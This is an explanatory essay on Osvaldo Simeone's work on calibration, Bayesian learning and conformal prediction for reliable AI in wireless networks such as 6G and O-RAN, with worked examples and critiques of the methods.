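# Osvaldo Simeone's case for quantifying uncertainty in AI for engineering systems

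## Accuracy, confidence and the two kinds of uncertainty

Osvaldo Simeone argues that an AI model used in an engineered system, such as a radio network or a robot, should provide a reliable estimate of how likely each of its decisions is to be wrong. In his view, a model that is usually right still makes a poor component if it gives no usable sign of when it is wrong, because the rest of the system cannot allow for its mistakes.

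Simeone is an information engineer whose work combines the mathematics of communication with machine learning. According to his Northeastern University London staff profile, he was at New Jersey Institute of Technology from 2006 to 2017 and King's College London from 2017 to 2025, and is now at Northeastern's London campus. He wrote the textbook *Machine Learning for Engineers* (2022) and holds an Open Fellowship from the EPSRC, Britain's public funder of engineering research, and an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council.

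Simeone won both grants with versions of the same argument. When he was awarded the £1 million fellowship, he contrasted his plans with a dominant model of AI "largely driven by a pursuit of accuracy" through centralised algorithms that need large amounts of data and computing power, according to King's College London's *King's engineers awarded prestigious research fellowships to make AI more trustworthy* (2022). In King's College London's *King's researchers awarded prestigious European Research Council Advanced Grants* (2025), he said the purpose of the ERC project, CONTRACT, is "turning AI from a reliability risk into a reliability asset". The project aims to give the AI in wireless networks a form of "error bars".

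The underlying idea is common in AI safety. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the goal as machine learning systems that "know what they don't know", and gives the example of a self-driving car that sounds an alarm when it meets a situation it cannot handle. CSET calls the problem open and widely studied. Simeone's contribution is to argue that engineers who build networks should take it on, and to work out what they would need to do.

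### Accuracy and calibration

A blog post by Simeone's group at King's College London explains the distinction the argument depends on, using the example of a demodulator, the part of a receiver that turns an incoming radio signal back into bits. In a common scheme called QPSK, the transmitter sends one of four symbols at a time, each representing two bits. For each received signal, an AI demodulator computes a probability for each of the four symbols and picks the most likely one.

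Accuracy is the share of those picks that are correct. Confidence is the probability that the model itself assigned to its pick. A model is well calibrated when confidence and accuracy agree, so that decisions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Writing $\hat{y}$ for the decision, $y$ for the true symbol and $c$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every confidence level } p.$$

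Engineers also use "calibration" for the work of adjusting a model, or its outputs, until it meets a stated reliability target.

Suppose a model makes 100 decisions at 95% confidence and gets 80 of them right. It is fairly accurate but overconfident by 15 percentage points, and an engineer who relied on that confidence would plan for five errors and get 20. If the model had made the same decisions with 80% confidence in each, its accuracy would be the same, but it would be calibrated on these decisions.

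A model can also be well calibrated but too inaccurate to be useful. For example, a demodulator that ignores the signal, picks one of the four symbols at random, and always reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because it is right a quarter of the time. Simeone's group treats accuracy and calibration as separate criteria and wants both.

The post also makes the stronger claim that perfect accuracy is generally neither feasible nor desirable, citing Alan Turing's remark that a machine cannot be both infallible and intelligent. The claim about feasibility is easy to defend for a radio receiver, since noise will sometimes make one symbol look exactly like another. The claim about desirability is weaker, because any operator would want a receiver that never erred, and such a receiver would not need confidence figures. But the last few points of accuracy may take more data and energy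 than a deployed system can spare, and a reliable confidence figure helps the system tolerate the errors that remain.

Engineers check calibration with a reliability diagram. They run the model on examples whose true answers they know, sort its decisions into bins by confidence, and work out the accuracy within each bin. The horizontal axis shows confidence and the vertical axis accuracy. A dashed diagonal marks the ideal, where the two are equal. Points below the diagonal mean that the model is overconfident; points above it mean that the model is right more often than its confidence suggests. Here are invented figures for 1,000 decisions by an overconfident demodulator:

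| Average confidence in the bin | Decisions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 5 points |
| 75% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 10 points |
| 95% | 700 | 560 | 80% | 15 points |

These points fall further below the diagonal of the reliability diagram as confidence rises. This is a bad pattern because a system is most likely to act without a second check on its most confident decisions. The average gap, weighted by the number of decisions in each bin, is 13 percentage points. This average is called the expected calibration error, and it is the usual way to summarize a reliability diagram in one number.

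A bin with few decisions gives only a rough estimate of accuracy on the diagram. If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points for a bin of 20 decisions and 1.5 for a bin of 700. Each point on the diagram is also an average over all the decisions in its bin, so opposite errors could cancel. A model could be overconfident for users at the edge of a cell and underconfident for users beside the mast, and the point could still lie on the diagonal.

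Calibrated confidence is useful mainly to the larger system around a model. The King's post argues that this system should handle decisions differently according to their confidence. A network might act immediately on decisions with confidence above 90% and pass the rest to a slower conventional algorithm. The post also proposes tracking a model's confidence over time, so that an operator can notice when conditions have changed. Neither use works if the model's confidence is 95% for every input.

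### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A demodulator's output may be uncertain because the signal is noisy or because the demodulator has not yet learned what signals look like on that channel. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, Simeone and Romano (2025) use the standard names for these two kinds of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process that generates the data, and more data cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge of that process, and additional relevant data or a better choice of model can reduce it.

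The simplest radio link shows both. A receiver picks up

$$y = hx + n,$$

where $x$ is the transmitted symbol (of magnitude one), $h$ is the channel, meaning the weakening and rotation that the signal undergoes on its way, and $n$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The receiver does not know $h$. To find it, the transmitter first sends pilots, which are test symbols that the receiver knows in advance. By averaging over $N$ pilots the receiver can estimate $h$ with an error of variance $\sigma^2/N$. When it then predicts how a given symbol will look on arrival, the variance of its prediction error is

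$$\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2/N}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Not knowing the channel adds 25% to the variance that noise alone would cause when the receiver has four pilots, and 1% when it has 100. More pilots don't reduce the noise term. A neural network has thousands of unknown parameters instead of this receiver's one, and no formula as simple, but its uncertainty divides into the same two parts.

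The formula also shows the source of much overconfidence. A receiver that treats its estimate of $h$ as exact drops the term $\sigma^2/N$ and so understates its uncertainty, most severely when pilots are few. According to the King's post, conventional training in general likewise settles on one set of parameters, ignores epistemic uncertainty, and tends towards overconfidence when examples are scarce. Simeone's first remedy was Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability distribution over many possible parameter settings.

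Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty call for different responses. If the doubt is epistemic, the receiver can request more pilots, or fall back on a conventional method until it has enough data. If the doubt is aleatoric, more pilots would waste airtime, and the sensible response is a safety margin, such as a lower data rate or a stronger error-correcting code. An engineer can't tell from a single confidence figure of 60% which response is needed.

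The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. Interference from a neighbouring cell looks like pure noise to a receiver with one antenna, but a second antenna or a model of the neighbour's schedule makes part of it predictable. Which uncertainty counts as irreducible therefore depends on what the receiver can measure and which models its designers allow. In practice, an engineer has to ask whether more data of the same kind would help, and can usually find out.

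Simeone emphasizes epistemic uncertainty because the systems he studies have little data to learn from. Large language models train on text from across the internet, but Simeone and Romano point out that a robot learns from demonstrations that take expensive expert time, and that the best way to control a telecoms network depends on the particular deployment, so relevant data are inherently scarce. Millions of examples from other cities may be little help in predicting the radio channel between a particular mast and street. Simeone and Romano describe the goal as moving from predictions that are useful on average to ones relevant to a specific deployment.

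### 6G, AI-native networks and O-RAN

Simeone's main example is mobile networks, above all 6G, the successor to 5G that engineers are now designing. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, calls 6G IMT-2030. According to ITU's *IMT-2030* (2026), an expert group agreed in February 2026 on 20 minimum performance requirements, seven of them new, and sent the draft for approval at a meeting scheduled for 1 December. The requirements cover six uses, including "artificial intelligence and communication".

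*Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026) gives typical targets of 50 to 200 gigabits per second, wireless delays of 0.1 to 1 millisecond, and between one million and 100 million devices per square kilometre. Engineers call such measured quantities, which a network must keep within limits, key performance indicators (KPIs). ITU cautions that its minimum levels do not "guarantee real-world deployment performance", so a network can pass its evaluation and still miss its KPIs in use, for example in a crowded station on a rainy day.

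3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies behind 4G and 5G, writes the detailed specifications. In June 2026 it fixed its timetable for 6G: service requirements by March 2027, the architecture by June 2028, the protocols by December 2028, and the last machine-readable definitions by March 2029 (Lipford, 2026, *June 3GPP meetings mark beginning of 6G era for public safety*). When it set the timetable, the study of the radio layer was about 39% complete and the report on system architecture about half done. The equipment maker Ericsson expects the first commercial systems in 2030 (*6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions*). Wang Zhiqin, vice-president of China's main telecoms research academy, gave much the same forecast in November 2026 (张, 2026, *6G研发进入关键窗口期*). Anyone who wants reliability checks on AI built into the architecture still has time to argue for them.

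Engineers describe 6G as "AI-native", meaning that AI models are part of the design from the start, rather than added to a finished design as in earlier generations, and make some of the decisions that run the network. In *Challenges and Opportunities in the Transition from 5G to 6G Networks*, Tahboub, Bodige and Tipping (2026) list spectrum allocation, routing, handling moving users and detecting anomalies among the functions involved. They also criticize existing work on AI for 6G for relying on simulation, which leaves open how these models behave on a live network.

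The engineering behind the phrase is still unsettled. Tomás (2026) reports in *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses* that, as of October 2026, 3GPP was still studying whether to put AI inside the existing network functions, support it through a separate AI domain, or adopt a design based on agents. Simeone's argument applies to all three options, though the choice will affect where an operator can add a check on a model's decisions.

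The radio access network (RAN), which consists of the base stations and the equipment that connects phones to the core of the network, already has a place for AI from outside. Operators traditionally bought much of the RAN as a closed package from one manufacturer. O-RAN, an open design specified by an industry body called the O-RAN Alliance, sets public interfaces between the parts so that an operator can mix suppliers. The Alliance began technical work on its 6G version in February 2026 and, according to Ericsson, may finish three to six months after 3GPP.

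O-RAN adds a RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), which can host third-party software. The Fast Mode's *The Evolution of Open RAN* describes the result as closed-loop control over open interfaces. The controller gathers measurements from the base stations, an AI app uses them to compute a decision, and the controller sends commands back. The cycle then repeats with new measurements. An AI app here is a self-contained program that runs one network function, such as dividing capacity among users.

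The apps differ in speed. An xApp runs in a near-real-time controller with a cycle of 10 milliseconds to one second, while an rApp runs in a slower controller and takes more than a second. Researchers have also proposed dApps for real-time control; *dApps* (2025) lists spectrum sensing and steering radio beams among their possible uses. No human operator can review individual decisions at an xApp's speed, so any check on them has to be automatic.

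Open interfaces also separate the people who train a model from the people responsible for the network. A vendor may truthfully quote 95% accuracy from tests on other operators' networks, but the buyer's streets, traffic and antennas are different, and the vendor may not let the buyer inspect the model. Simeone's later work starts from this situation, first with conformal prediction, which turns any model's output into a set of answers with a chosen probability of containing the true one, and then with CONTRACT, which aims to provide guarantees over an app's whole working life. An xApp at the fast end of its range can make 100 decisions a second. If it reports 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time, the operator will plan for five wrong decisions a second and get 20.

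## 2021 to 2023: the argument against accuracy alone, and the Bayesian remedy

Simeone's group argued against accuracy as the only design goal in the King's College London blog post on demodulators, *Is Accuracy Sufficient for AI in 6G? No, Calibration is Equally Important* (2022). In *Towards Efficient and Trustworthy AI Through Hardware-Algorithm-Communication Co-Design* (2023), Rajendran, Simeone and Al-Hashimi extended the case from radio receivers to AI in general. Simeone also spoke on the subject at EUSIPCO 2023, a European signal-processing conference, in a talk called "How To Know When You Don't Know: AI for Engineering and 6G".

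### Why confidence matters to the rest of a system

The group takes errors to be inevitable, so it judges a model by what the rest of the system can do with its output. Rajendran and colleagues argue that an AI model's value in a complex system typically depends less on its own accuracy than on its role in several decision-making processes, each involving other algorithms and human users.

Suppose, for example, that a radio transmitter sends the same bit twice, and the receiver's demodulator reads the first copy as 0 with 99% confidence and the second as 1 with 90% confidence. The decoder, the part of the receiver that corrects errors, combines odds of 99 to 1 for 0 with odds of 9 to 1 for 1, gets 11 to 1 in favour of 0, and chooses 0. But if the demodulator is right only 80% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, the first copy gives odds of only 4 to 1 for 0. The combined odds are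 then 9 to 4 in favour of 1, so the decoder has chosen the less likely bit even though its arithmetic is correct.

Rajendran and colleagues apply the argument to robots and digital twins. A robot that uses a language model to take instructions in ordinary language should detect when it cannot interpret an instruction safely and ask the user to clarify. A digital twin, a simulator of a particular real system, should flag conditions its data do not cover, because the operator will apply the twin's answers to real equipment.

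The paper treats reliability as calibration. It cites engineering applications as the reason for setting aside two other common requirements, explainability and resistance to adversarial inputs (inputs that an attacker has altered to cause an error). This choice suits a system that passes the model's output to another algorithm, which can act on a probability but not on a written explanation. However, calibration is an average over ordinary inputs, so a well-calibrated model may still be confidently wrong on an input that an attacker has designed.

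Rajendran and colleagues also say that accuracy and calibration often trade off, since a more cautious model may be right less often. This is far from a general rule, because lowering a model's confidence from 95% to 80% does not by itself change which answer it ranks first, and both accuracy and calibration improved in the group's own demodulator experiment.

Language models are the paper's most familiar example of overconfidence. CSET recalls an exchange from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, in which the chatbot named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal, switched to the sailfish, and then switched back. The models of 2026 are far more capable, but greater capability does not guarantee better calibration. Rajendran and colleagues cite evidence that larger models tended to have a higher calibration error even when their accuracy improved. In December 2025 MCML (2025),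 a machine learning research centre in Munich, still wrote that fine-tuned language models, which are trained further for a particular task, "often display overconfidence in their predictions". This general statement includes no error rate, so it does not show how well calibrated the leading models are today.

### From one parameter setting to many

Conventional training tends to produce overconfident models when data is scarce, because the model's confidence reflects only the one parameter setting that training returns. Many other settings fit the data about equally well, and they can disagree on inputs unlike those in the data.

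Suppose two demodulators fit a few pilots equally well. For a new signal, one gives a probability of 0.9 that the transmitted bit is 1, and the other gives 0.1. A receiver with only one of these models will decide with 90% confidence. But if the pilots give no reason to prefer either model, the justified probability is the average, 0.5.

Bayesian learning keeps all the plausible settings and gives each a weight. The designer supplies a prior $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution over the parameters $\theta$ that expresses what is known before any data arrive, and a likelihood $p(z \mid \theta)$, the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to a data point $z$. Bayes' rule combines them with the data $\mathcal{D} = \{z_1, \dots, z_n\}$ into a posterior:

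$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid \theta).$$

A setting has a high weight if the prior favours it and it fits the data. The posterior is wide with few data points and narrows as more arrive, so its width represents epistemic uncertainty.

A neural network has too many parameters for an exact calculation, so engineers look for a simpler distribution $q$ that comes close to the posterior. Simeone and Romano describe this as minimizing a quantity called the free energy, which can be written as

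$$n\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}[L(\theta)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

Here $L$ is the average loss on the training data, and the KL divergence measures how far $q$ departs from the prior. With $\beta = 1$, this is standard Bayesian learning. With $\beta = 0$, the prior has no effect and the search ends at a single best-fitting setting, as in conventional training.

To make a prediction, the receiver draws several settings from $q$, runs the network with each, and averages the resulting probabilities. The models it runs form an ensemble. King's College London points out that weather forecasters routinely use ensembles to quantify uncertainty.

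### Measuring disagreement

An average prediction of 0.5 could mean that the models disagree or that they all find the signal ambiguous. To tell these cases apart, Simeone and Romano use a measure based on entropy. For a bit that is 1 with probability $p$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which runs from 0 bits, when the answer is certain, to 1 bit, when $p = 0.5$. The measure of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

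$$I = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction}).$$

The average prediction is 0.5 in all of these examples:

| Models' probabilities that the bit is 1 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy (aleatoric) | $I$ (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

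When the models give 0.9 and 0.1, each assigns a high probability to a different answer, and more pilots should help determine which model to trust. When both give 0.5, the measure is zero, and by this account more pilots will not help. $I$ is the mutual information between the parameters and the next observation, or how much one more data point should reveal about the right parameters. Engineers therefore also use it to choose which data to collect.

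Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics but deny that $I$ measures ignorance. A learner with no idea where the probability lies between 0 and 1 scores only 0.28 bits, while one who has narrowed it to either 0 or 1 clearly knows more but scores the maximum of 1. They conclude that $I$ measures conflict between hypotheses. It also depends on where the hypotheses lie. Predictions spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 score 0.04 bits, while predictions spread evenly over an equally wide interval, from 0.45 to 0.85, score 0.08.

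Their experiments on image classifiers suggest that the problem also arises in practice. In three cases out of four, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew, even though the noise in a set of images does not depend on how many of them a model trains on. When the team shrank the images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed flat and very low. The estimates also depended on the method. For shapes unlike any in training, one way of approximating the posterior gave about five times as much total uncertainty as an ensemble of ten networks.

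This is a serious difficulty for an operator who uses the split to choose a response. If a lack of data inflates the aleatoric estimate, the operator will add a safety margin when more pilots would have solved the problem. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) later pointed to research that casts doubt on whether the two uncertainties separate cleanly in large networks. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a finding that existing estimators do little better than chance when aleatoric uncertainty is substantial, as it often is in radio.

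*An Isotropic Approach* splits variance instead of entropy, and describes this alternative as free of the faults that Wimmer and colleagues identified. For a single bit, the epistemic part is the variance of the models' probabilities. This measure no longer depends on location, since both intervals of width 0.4 score 0.013. But complete ignorance still scores only 0.083, well below the 0.25 for an even split between models certain of 0 and models certain of 1.

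These criticisms apply to the split between the two uncertainties, not to the ensemble's averaged confidence, which can be well calibrated even if the split is poor.

### A demodulator that learns from eight pilots

In *Learning to Learn to Demodulate with Uncertainty Quantification via Bayesian Meta-Learning* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2021), Simeone's group tested the calibration of Bayesian ensembles on a simulated receiver that serves many small wireless devices. They chose this setting because such devices transmit rarely and briefly, which leaves the receiver few pilots to learn from. The devices used 16-QAM, which has 16 possible symbols, compared with four in QPSK. Each device had its own random channel and its own hardware imperfection, which distorted the symbols before transmission.

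The receiver got eight pilots from each new device, each a different one of the 16 possible symbols. A neural network trained on these alone had no examples of the other eight, so it got at least half of its decisions wrong. The team therefore used meta-learning, or "learning to learn", which uses pilots from earlier devices to find a good starting point for training on the next one. An inner loop uses four pilots from one earlier device to adapt the demodulator to that device. An outer loop tests the adapted demodulator on further symbols from the same device and adjusts the starting point to improve the next adaptation.

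Ordinary meta-learning produces one starting value for each of the network's roughly 1,800 parameters. The Bayesian version produces a mean and a spread for each, and these serve as the prior for the next device. This prior comes from data on earlier devices, which partly answers the worry that a designer has to guess it. After adapting to the eight pilots, the Bayesian receiver drew 100 parameter settings and averaged their predictions.

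In tests on 50 new devices, both versions made clearly fewer errors than either conventional training or a standard receiver without AI, and the Bayesian version made slightly fewer than the ordinary one. The two versions differed more in calibration. Given enough earlier devices, the expected calibration error of Bayesian meta-learning was roughly half that of ordinary meta-learning. In the reliability diagram for 16 earlier devices, the ordinary version was overconfident, while the Bayesian version's confidence closely matched its accuracy.

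This is good evidence that averaging over parameter settings helps when pilots are few, but the case was favourable. The simulator drew the new devices from the same distribution as the earlier ones, so the learned prior suited them. A longer version of the paper, *Bayesian Active Meta-Learning for Few Pilot Demodulation and Equalization*, reports that calibration error rose with the number of earlier transmissions, which the team attributes to overfitting. It also reports that the team multiplied the prior's term in the free energy by 0.1 to give the pilots more influence, so the ensemble that performed well was a compromise between Bayesian and conventional training.

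Cohen and colleagues had a good reason to study demodulators, because the case for calibration is strongest where a system cannot easily check its outputs. A receiver can verify a decoded message with a checksum that the transmitter adds, but it has no such check on the individual symbols that the demodulator passes to the decoder. However, the team measured the demodulator on its own and left the effect on the decoder to future work, so the experiment did not test the claim that better calibration improves the whole system.

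The main drawback is the extra computation, because an ensemble of 100 models needs 100 runs of the network for every symbol. This is more practical for a network with 1,800 parameters than for one with billions. Wimmer and colleagues note that ensembles of separately trained deep networks usually have only five to ten members because they take so much computation. The extra computation is awkward for Rajendran and colleagues, who object to the pursuit of accuracy partly because it uses so much energy. They cite an estimate of 2,638 megawatt-hours for training Meta's LLaMA model. They look to new hardware for a solution and propose using the natural randomness of chips and communication channels to represent uncertainty, instead of treating that randomness as a defect.

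Bayesian learning can also reduce the amount of data needed. In a second experiment in the longer paper, an algorithm used the spread of the posterior to choose which channel to simulate next. It searched for the parameter settings least plausible given the channels already simulated, then generated data from a channel that those settings would suit. It needed far fewer simulated channels than random selection did to reach a low error on an equalizer, the part of a receiver that undoes the channel's distortion. Ordinary training can't guide the choice in this way because it produces a single parameter setting, with no record of which alternatives remain unexplored.

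### When the assumed model is wrong

A Bayesian model's confidence is only as good as its prior and likelihood. If no setting of the parameters describes the real process, more data will narrow the posterior without making it correct. Simeone and Romano accept this and add that $I$ meaningfully measures epistemic uncertainty only if both the prior and the likelihood are sound.

*Robust Bayesian Learning for Reliable Wireless AI* (Zecchin, 2022), which presents joint work with Simeone and three other colleagues, illustrates the problem with a signal drawn from two bell curves. One, centred at 2, supplies 70% of the values, and the other, centred at −2, supplies 30%. Each has a variance of 2. The model assumes a single bell curve with a variance of 1 and learns only its centre. With plenty of data, the posterior settles at the overall mean of 0.8, which lies between the two peaks. The model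 then predicts values with a variance of about 1, although the true variance is 5.4. Every member of the ensemble makes nearly the same prediction, so $I$ is close to zero even though the model is badly overconfident.

Outliers cause a separate problem because conventional and Bayesian training both normally use the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the observed value. This loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so a few samples corrupted by interference can pull the model towards them. Zecchin argues that both problems are common in wireless systems, where devices can run only small models and interference contaminates the training data.

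The group's remedy, robust Bayesian learning, changes the loss in two ways:

$$-\log_t\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p(z \mid \theta_i)\right), \qquad -\log_t(p) = \frac{1 - p^{1-t}}{1-t}.$$

First, it scores the average prediction of $m$ models, whereas standard Bayesian learning scores each model separately and then averages the losses. A model near one peak is no longer penalized heavily for missing the other if another model in the ensemble covers it. Second, it replaces the logarithm with a function whose loss cannot exceed $1/(1-t)$ for $t$ below 1. With $t = 0.5$, a sample the model gives a probability of 0.0001 has a loss of 1.98, compared with 9.21 under the ordinary logarithm.

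The team tried the method on modulation classification, in which a neural network identifies a transmitter's modulation scheme. Interference affected 30% of the dataset's samples, but the team tested the network on clean signals. Setting $t$ below 1 improved calibration, and averaging over four models improved accuracy. In another test, 20% of the data used to train a generator of artificial radio channels came from the wrong type of channel. Setting $t$ below 1 made the generator's output more realistic and helped it recognize channels of the wrong type.

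Both results support the claim that the method limits the damage from bad data, but they depend on a judgement about which data are bad. Testing on clean signals makes sense if the interference occurred only during data collection. If the same interference is present when the network is in use, the network must handle such samples, and a method that gives them less weight could leave the model overconfident where conditions are worst. The designer must also choose $t$, $m$ and the weight of the prior, which the team set at only 0.01 for modulation classification. The best values depend on faults that the designer may not know about.

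Robust Bayesian learning reduces the harm from a wrong assumption, but it does not guarantee how often the resulting confidence will be right. In *Calibrating AI Models for Few-Shot Demodulation VIA Conformal Prediction*, Cohen, Park and colleagues in Simeone's group acknowledge that formal guarantees of calibration for Bayesian learning hold only under strong assumptions about the unknown process generating the data. The problem is more basic for an operator who buys an AI app from an outside vendor, because Bayesian learning is a way of training models and the vendor has already trained this one.

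## From late 2022: conformal prediction and guarantees for any model

In October 2022 Simeone's group turned to conformal prediction, which builds sets of possible answers from a model's outputs alone, so an operator can use it on a vendor's finished app.

The new method came with a stricter standard. According to Imperial College London's abstract for Simeone's February 2024 seminar, *Conformal Prediction for Reliable AI-Based Wireless Communications*, AI tools must offer "the same verifiable reliability guarantees expected from conventional model-based methods" before engineers adopt them on a large scale. The designer of a conventional receiver calculates its error rate from a mathematical model of the channel. The result is only as good as that model, but other engineers can check it.

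Bayesian learning cannot offer an equivalent guarantee for a neural network trained on finite data. Simeone and Romano describe its validity as asymptotic, meaning that it holds only as the amount of data grows without limit. Simpler remedies have no guarantee either. Temperature scaling, for example, rescales a model's raw outputs by a single number fitted to held-out examples. In *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction*, Cohen, Park and colleagues (2022) point out that such methods can overfit those examples. Conformal prediction dates from the late 1990s, but the team knew of no earlier use of it in AI for communication systems.

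### Split conformal prediction step by step

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train a model on one part of the data, or take a model that someone else has trained.
2. Run the model on the calibration data, which are $m$ labelled examples kept out of training. Give each example a score that measures the model's error. A common score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
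3. Choose a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, sort the scores, and take the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(m+1)\rceil$-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, score every possible answer as if it were the true one, and keep each answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

The answers that remain form the prediction set $C(x)$. Its coverage, the probability that it contains the true answer $y$, satisfies

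$$P(y \in C(x)) \geq 1-\alpha.$$

Suppose there are 99 calibration examples and the operator tolerates a miss rate of 10%. The threshold is then the 90th smallest calibration score. The new example must be exchangeable with the calibration examples, which means that the joint distribution of all 100 does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Whenever it is, the set contains the true answer. This guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model.

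Now take a four-symbol demodulator, and suppose that the 90th smallest score is 0.8. The prediction set keeps every symbol with a probability of at least 0.2:

| Symbol | Probability, clear signal | Score | Probability, ambiguous signal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

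The demodulator returns only A for the clear signal, but both A and B for the ambiguous one. In channel decoding, engineers call a receiver that returns several candidates a list decoder.

An overconfident demodulator sometimes gives the true symbol a very low probability. These errors produce high scores in the calibration data, which raise the threshold and enlarge the sets. If the 90th smallest score were 0.97, even the clear signal's set would contain both A and B.

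The method also needs a minimum amount of calibration data. With eight examples and a miss rate of 10%, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight scores. The threshold is therefore set to infinity, and every set contains all four symbols.

### Experiments on receivers and radio channels

Cohen and colleagues first tested the method on demodulation, then extended the study to modulation classification and channel prediction. They aimed for 90% coverage throughout and compared the conformal sets with naive ones built from the model's own confidence. For a choice among symbols or modulation schemes, the naive method adds answers from most to least probable until their total probability reaches 90%. For a numerical prediction, it takes the interval between the model's estimates of the 5th and 95th percentiles.

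In the demodulation experiment, a simulated receiver had to distinguish eight symbols distorted by noise, a random rotation and faulty transmitter hardware. Each of the 50 trials used a new channel and 100 test symbols. When pilots were scarce, the naive sets fell short of 90% coverage, whether they came from a single network or a Bayesian ensemble of 20. The conformal sets exceeded 90% by including more symbols, and they shrank as the number of pilots grew. They were also generally smaller when the scores came from the Bayesian ensemble rather than the single network.

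Splitting a handful of pilots between training and calibration leaves few for either. The team therefore also tried cross-validation, which trains several models, each on part of the pilots, and scores every pilot with a model that did not train on it. This produced smaller prediction sets, but in theory it guarantees only about 80% coverage when the target is 90%. Measured coverage stayed above 90%, but an operator who needs a guarantee of 90% would have to set $\alpha$ at about 0.05 and accept larger sets.

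For modulation classification, the network chose among 24 schemes. Devices sharing a band can use this classification to tell licensed users from unlicensed ones. The team had 4,800 examples for training and calibration, all with fairly strong signals, and repeated the experiment 32 times. The naive sets missed the target coverage on average, and their coverage varied widely between runs. Every conformal method met the target with less variation. Cross-validation with six models gave smaller sets than a single split.

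The channel prediction experiment used signal strengths recorded on two radio links. Because a radio channel changes over time, the team used online conformal prediction, a variant that adjusts the interval after each prediction and guarantees coverage only as a long-run average. Coverage converged to the 90% target, with intervals about 8% wider than the naive ones, whose coverage fell short.

The coverage results for the first two tasks were largely expected, because calibration and test examples came from the same source, so the theorem applied. The more informative findings are that the models' own confidence fell short, even with a Bayesian ensemble, and that the remedy for channel prediction had so little downside.

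### From a prediction set to a safe decision

A network must still take one action when a prediction set contains several answers. In *Conformal Calibration*, Simeone, Park and Zecchin (2025) recommend preparing for the worst answer in the set. If an action is safe for every answer in a set with 90% coverage, it is safe for the true answer at least 90% of the time. They cite a proof that this approach is optimal for a broad class of problems in which the distribution is unknown.

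Their example is an unlicensed transmitter that shares a band with a licensed receiver. The interference depends on the transmitter's power and on the gain of the channel between the two devices. The transmitter does not know this gain, so it uses an AI model to predict it, then sets its power so that interference would stay within the limit even at the highest gain in the prediction set.

The same approach can enforce a limit on average interference. Suppose that interference stays below $\gamma$ with probability at least $1-\beta$ and can never exceed $R_{\max}$. Its average is then at most

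$$\gamma + \beta R_{\max}.$$

If the maximum is 6 units and the set has 90% coverage, keeping the worst case in the set below 0.4 units keeps the average below $0.4 + 0.1 \times 6 = 1$ unit.

How much power the transmitter may use depends on the shape of the set. Suppose the gain usually stays near 1.0 but falls to about 0.2 in three cases out of ten, when something blocks the path. The model's best single prediction is 1.0. If the score measures distance from that prediction, 90% coverage requires a set that extends about 0.8 either side of it, from 0.2 to 1.8. The transmitter must then limit its power as if the gain could reach 1.8, which never happens.

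If a model generates several sample predictions, some near 1.0 and others near 0.2, the distance to the nearest sample is a better score. An allowance of perhaps 0.05 is then enough, and the set splits into two narrow ranges, the higher of which ends at 1.05. The transmitter can use about 1.7 times as much power with the same guarantee. Simeone and colleagues show one channel where this kind of score allows markedly more power with the same AI model, but a single case does not establish how large the effect usually is.

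### The limits of the guarantee

The guarantees of conformal prediction depend on exchangeability, so the Imperial seminar abstract overstates them by calling them "assumption-free". The guaranteed coverage is an average over inputs and over possible sets of calibration data.

Average coverage can hide low coverage for a minority of users. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true answer 95% of the time for the 80% of users near the mast, but only 70% of the time for the 20% at the edge of the cell. Average coverage is then 90%, so a 90% guarantee still holds. Simeone and Romano note that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without strong assumptions about the data. An operator could calibrate separately for users at the edge, but would need enough labelled examples from them.

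Coverage also depends on which calibration examples the operator happens to collect. For continuous scores and a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 percentage points with 99 examples and 9 points with nine examples. With nine examples, about 13% of calibration sets give coverage below 80%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) uses synthetic data to illustrate this problem. The guaranteed average is a good guide to the coverage a user will get with 1,000 examples, but not with a small set.

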